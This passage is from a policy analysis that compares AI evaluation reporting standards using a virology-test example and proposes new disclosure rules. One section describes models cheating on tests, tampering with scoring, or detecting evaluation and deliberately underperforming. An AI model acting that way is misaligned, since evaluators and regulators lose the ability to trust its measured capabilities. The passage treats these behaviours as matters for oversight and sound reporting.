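The documents complement one another fairly well. A developer that published the STREAM entry, added ISED's disclosure of interests and limited its claim as NIST suggests would cover every row except the outside check. It would also satisfy most of SB 53, leaving only the summary of outside involvement and the steps taken under the developer's own framework to report. The Code would still require new testing and a separate filing.

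### Where the standards conflict

#### Threat models

The Frontier Model Forum would share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, whereas STREAM expects a public report to name the actor, the route and the capability. A report can satisfy both by giving only the minimum detail STREAM requires. For example, "a small group with undergraduate training, a known virus, and help with failed experiments" doesn't identify the virus, the method or the equipment, and it reveals no more than the research question and scientific field that the Forum would already publish.

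The conflict begins at full credit, which also requires the developer to explain why the capability matters. The template by McCaslin and colleagues suggests relating it to "current bottlenecks". Saying that laboratory experiments often fail reveals little, but naming the step at which most amateur attempts fail would tell an attacker where to concentrate. The developer could publish the type of help and give the precise step to an outside party, whose attestation would earn the credit.

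#### Elicitation

The Forum also reserves elicitation details for trusted networks, while under STREAM the public report should include prompts, tools and settings. The Forum's compromise is to publish the hours spent and general principles such as tool use. This covers part of STREAM's minimum, and an attestation can cover the rest.

Training data is harder to report. Suppose the developer had also trained the model on virology papers to raise its score. For full credit, STREAM requires a short description of the data or methods. The Forum would keep specific training data private, even from trusted networks, though government agencies may see it when appropriate. A government institute could therefore provide the attestation under both documents, but a private evaluator might not be allowed to see the data, which would leave the work to a few institutes.

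#### Alarming results

The Forum and STREAM mostly agree on how to report the 62% score, because some of the Forum's experts wanted greater openness about claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model had scored 90%, the Forum would have accepted a report with little more than the overall risk level, while STREAM would still have called for the highest score.

STREAM's case for publishing the score is stronger. An attacker could learn that the model is good at virology from a rating of "high risk" as well as from a score of 90%. Publishing the number adds little risk and lets outsiders judge whether the safeguards are adequate. It makes more sense to withhold the questions, the prompts that worked and the topics on which the model did best.

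#### Commercial secrets

The Code allows a developer to leave commercially sensitive material out of its public summary. SB 53, the Forum and STREAM also accept commercial reasons for withholding at least some details, though SB 53 requires a justification and STREAM an attestation. ISED lets developers withhold only safety-critical datasets, insights from adversarial testing, and test sets that could contaminate training data. A developer with commercially valuable but harmless testing software would therefore have to describe it under ISED's minimum but could leave it out of its summary under the Code.

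#### Format and statistics

STREAM gives credit only for facts in the model report itself, while the Code lets a developer refer the AI Office to earlier filings. Text written for one standard may therefore need rewriting for the other.

STREAM and ISED also differ on which interval the developer can report. Suppose the developer ran the 50 questions ten times and reported the narrow interval for benchmark accuracy. This would satisfy STREAM, which lets the developer choose the measure, but not ISED, which defines the interval as the range expected from a different set of similar questions. Reporting the wider interval would satisfy both.

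### What nearly all of them omit

#### Tests run but not reported

STREAM scores only the tests that appear in a model report, so leaving out a whole test doesn't lower a developer's score on its test criteria. The developer must still confirm the highest score on each reported test and mention other important influences on its conclusion. The Code comes closer to requiring every result, because developers must give the AI Office "all results" relevant to understanding the risks, but the developer decides which are relevant. SB 53 covers only assessments under the developer's own framework. Neither ISED's minimum nor any of NIST's nine practices calls for a list of the tests an evaluator ran.

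The omission can easily make a model look less capable than it is. A model that would get 70% of such questions right in the long run has about a 14% chance of scoring 62% or less on a single 50-question test. If the developer ran five comparable tests and published only the lowest score, the chance of publishing 62% or less would be about 53%. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that have tested several variants of a model on general benchmarks, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

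A rule could require developers to write one line for every dangerous capability test, saying whether they reported it, withheld it as hazardous or abandoned it as faulty. This would take little work, because testing software usually logs its runs. Deciding what counts as a test would be harder. Testers may try a prompt on a few questions hundreds of times, and a list of every attempt would be useless. But if the list excluded exploratory work, developers could call any unwelcome test exploratory.

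Of the six missing rules, this rule would add the most information for the least money. The best cut-off is probably when testers fix their settings for a final run. If they registered those settings beforehand, others could check the cut-off, and Reuel and colleagues cite a draft protocol, Prep-eval, for registering and reporting AI evaluations. A test's name could be hazardous if it revealed a specific worry, but a label such as "biology test 7" would avoid that.

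#### Results that are not benchmarks

STREAM's marked criteria and NIST's draft cover benchmarks, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limits its guide to automated tests. The Code, ISED and SB 53 also cover other methods, but only in general terms. The Code lists red teaming and uplift studies as examples of evaluations and requires developers to describe how they ran and scored them, but it doesn't specify what facts a red-team report needs.

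In the STREAM entry, the developer says that red teaming was its second most important evidence. A useful rule would require developers to report how many people took part, their expertise, the hours they spent, what counted as success, how often they succeeded and what they could have found by web search. These facts would take a paragraph and reveal nothing about how the attacks worked.

The objections are more serious for red teaming than for benchmarks. Success rates depend on which attacks people try, so a developer could add many hopeless attempts to lower the rate. A fixed reporting form might also encourage testers to repeat attacks that are easy to count instead of investigating odd results. Full transcripts would help outsiders judge the work, but they would also show attackers which approaches succeeded. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a short list of facts about the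 exercise and give the transcripts to a government institute.

Uplift studies need a different checklist, and a report that gives only the difference between two groups can mislead. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were highly doubtful that planning exercises on paper are a good stand-in for realistic threats. In laboratory studies, for example, one participant may contaminate a shared workspace and spoil other people's samples, or training only the group with the model may also teach that group some biology. A reporting rule would have to cover such events as well as the sample size. Trials are already expensive, so developers might respond to a long form by running fewer of them.

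#### Cheating and evaluation awareness

A model could score high by finding the answers or tampering with the scoring, or score low by detecting that it is being tested and deliberately underperforming.

STREAM asks developers to report only whether they checked the training data for the test's questions. The Code requires precautions against deception, which the Model Report should describe. The Code, ISED and SB 53 don't require the developer to report how often the model cheated or said it suspected it was being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report when a model voices awareness of being tested.

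For the virology test, a rule could require someone to read all 50 answers, along with the model's reasoning, and report how many mention a test or show the model looking for the answer key. If web search was on, the reader would also check whether the model found the questions online. This might take a day. If none of the 50 answers showed any of this behavior, the true rate on similar questions could still be as high as 7%.

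The strongest argument against a rule is that a developer that looks bad whenever its model writes "this seems to be a test" could train the model to stop writing it. The count of such remarks would fall to zero while the awareness remained, and testers would lose one of their few clues. Publishing the cues that gave the test away could also teach later models what tests look like, if the text entered their training data. The rule should therefore require only a count, with no target or penalty, and the cues should be shared only with trusted parties. Developers should also have to disclose whether they trained the model in a way that discourages such remarks.

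#### Changes after testing

If the developer adds web search to its product two months after release, the published score of 62% no longer measures what customers can do with the model.

Measure 7.6 of the Code calls for an update to the Model Report if access to additional tools materially undermines the case for release. The developer sends the update to the AI Office and publishes a new summary only where "necessary". California requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but adding a tool might not count as a substantial modification. STREAM calls for a forecast of improvements and, if the developer did not test the released version, an estimate of the difference between it and the tested version. Neither STREAM nor the Canadian minimum requires a developer to mark a published result as out of date, and none of NIST's practices covers this.

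The expiry entry that Staufer and colleagues proposed for audit cards would address this. The developer would write, "This result no longer holds if we add tools, extend the model's working time or train it further." After any such change, it would add a dated note to the report, much as OpenAI does in its change log for GPT-6 Astra.

Retesting takes far more work than writing a note, and developers change their products constantly. If every note led to demands for a new test, developers would make the conditions vague or call each change minor. There is also a small risk that a note could alert attackers to a new ability before the safeguards are ready. The rule could allow a short delay and require a note without requiring a new test, so that readers would at least know which results to distrust.

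#### Proof that the report is true

A developer could invent its numbers and still meet every STREAM criterion. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often won't be able to see poor compliance with the criteria that apply only in some circumstances, and they cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning. Outside evaluators under the Code run their own tests, which may reveal a suspicious gap between their results and the developer's, but they don't have to confirm the developer's figures. The AI Office can ask for the records, and California can punish a materially false statement if somebody discovers it. Outsiders can check the most when evaluators who follow NIST release transcripts, but releasing them is optional.

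One remedy is a spot check, in which an independent reviewer picks a few facts at random and traces them to the original records. If the virology entry contained 30 checkable facts and three were false, a reviewer who checked five would catch at least one false one about 43% of the time. That could be enough to deter a company that publishes several reports a year, and the check would also catch honest mistakes.

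The objections to these checks are mostly practical. Few people are qualified to check weapons tests, and they would need access to records containing dangerous questions and details of unreleased models. A developer could hire a friendly reviewer or prepare a cleaned-up set of records, so the reviewer would have to choose which facts to check and get the records directly from the testing system. Illinois's audits could include these checks from 2028, though the act doesn't require them.

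#### What an attestation must say

STREAM is the only one of the five that calls for an attestation when a developer withholds details, but it sets almost no terms for the contents. The developer of the virology test might withhold 49 questions and the data that stopped the model from refusing. A useful attestation would read something like this:

> Two of our virologists spent three days reading all 50 questions, the answer key and the training data. We marked ten answers ourselves and agreed with the developer on all of them. Nothing in the withheld material contradicts the developer's report, but we consider its threshold lenient. The developer did not pay us or edit this statement.

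A rule could require the five kinds of fact in this example: what the reviewers saw, who they were and how long they took, what they checked themselves, whether the withheld material would change the conclusion, and what relationship they had with the developer. Without the fourth fact, readers can't tell whether the missing details matter. SecureBio already promises to say whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions.

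Institutes may resist giving an opinion on a company's conclusion because it could expose them to legal or political pressure. They might end up signing the same standard sentence for every developer. Each attestation would also take scarce experts days of work, which could delay a release or push developers towards less careful reviewers. A developer that disliked one institute's draft might try another, so it should have to disclose every party it approached.

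An institute's honest attestation could help attackers if it revealed that the withheld material made the model look much more dangerous. The institute could tell the developer and the government first and publish after the developer had fixed the problem, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for model vulnerabilities. To keep attackers from inferring a problem from its silence, the institute would need to be able to publish a neutral notice that its review was continuing, and it would have to use the same notice for routine delays.
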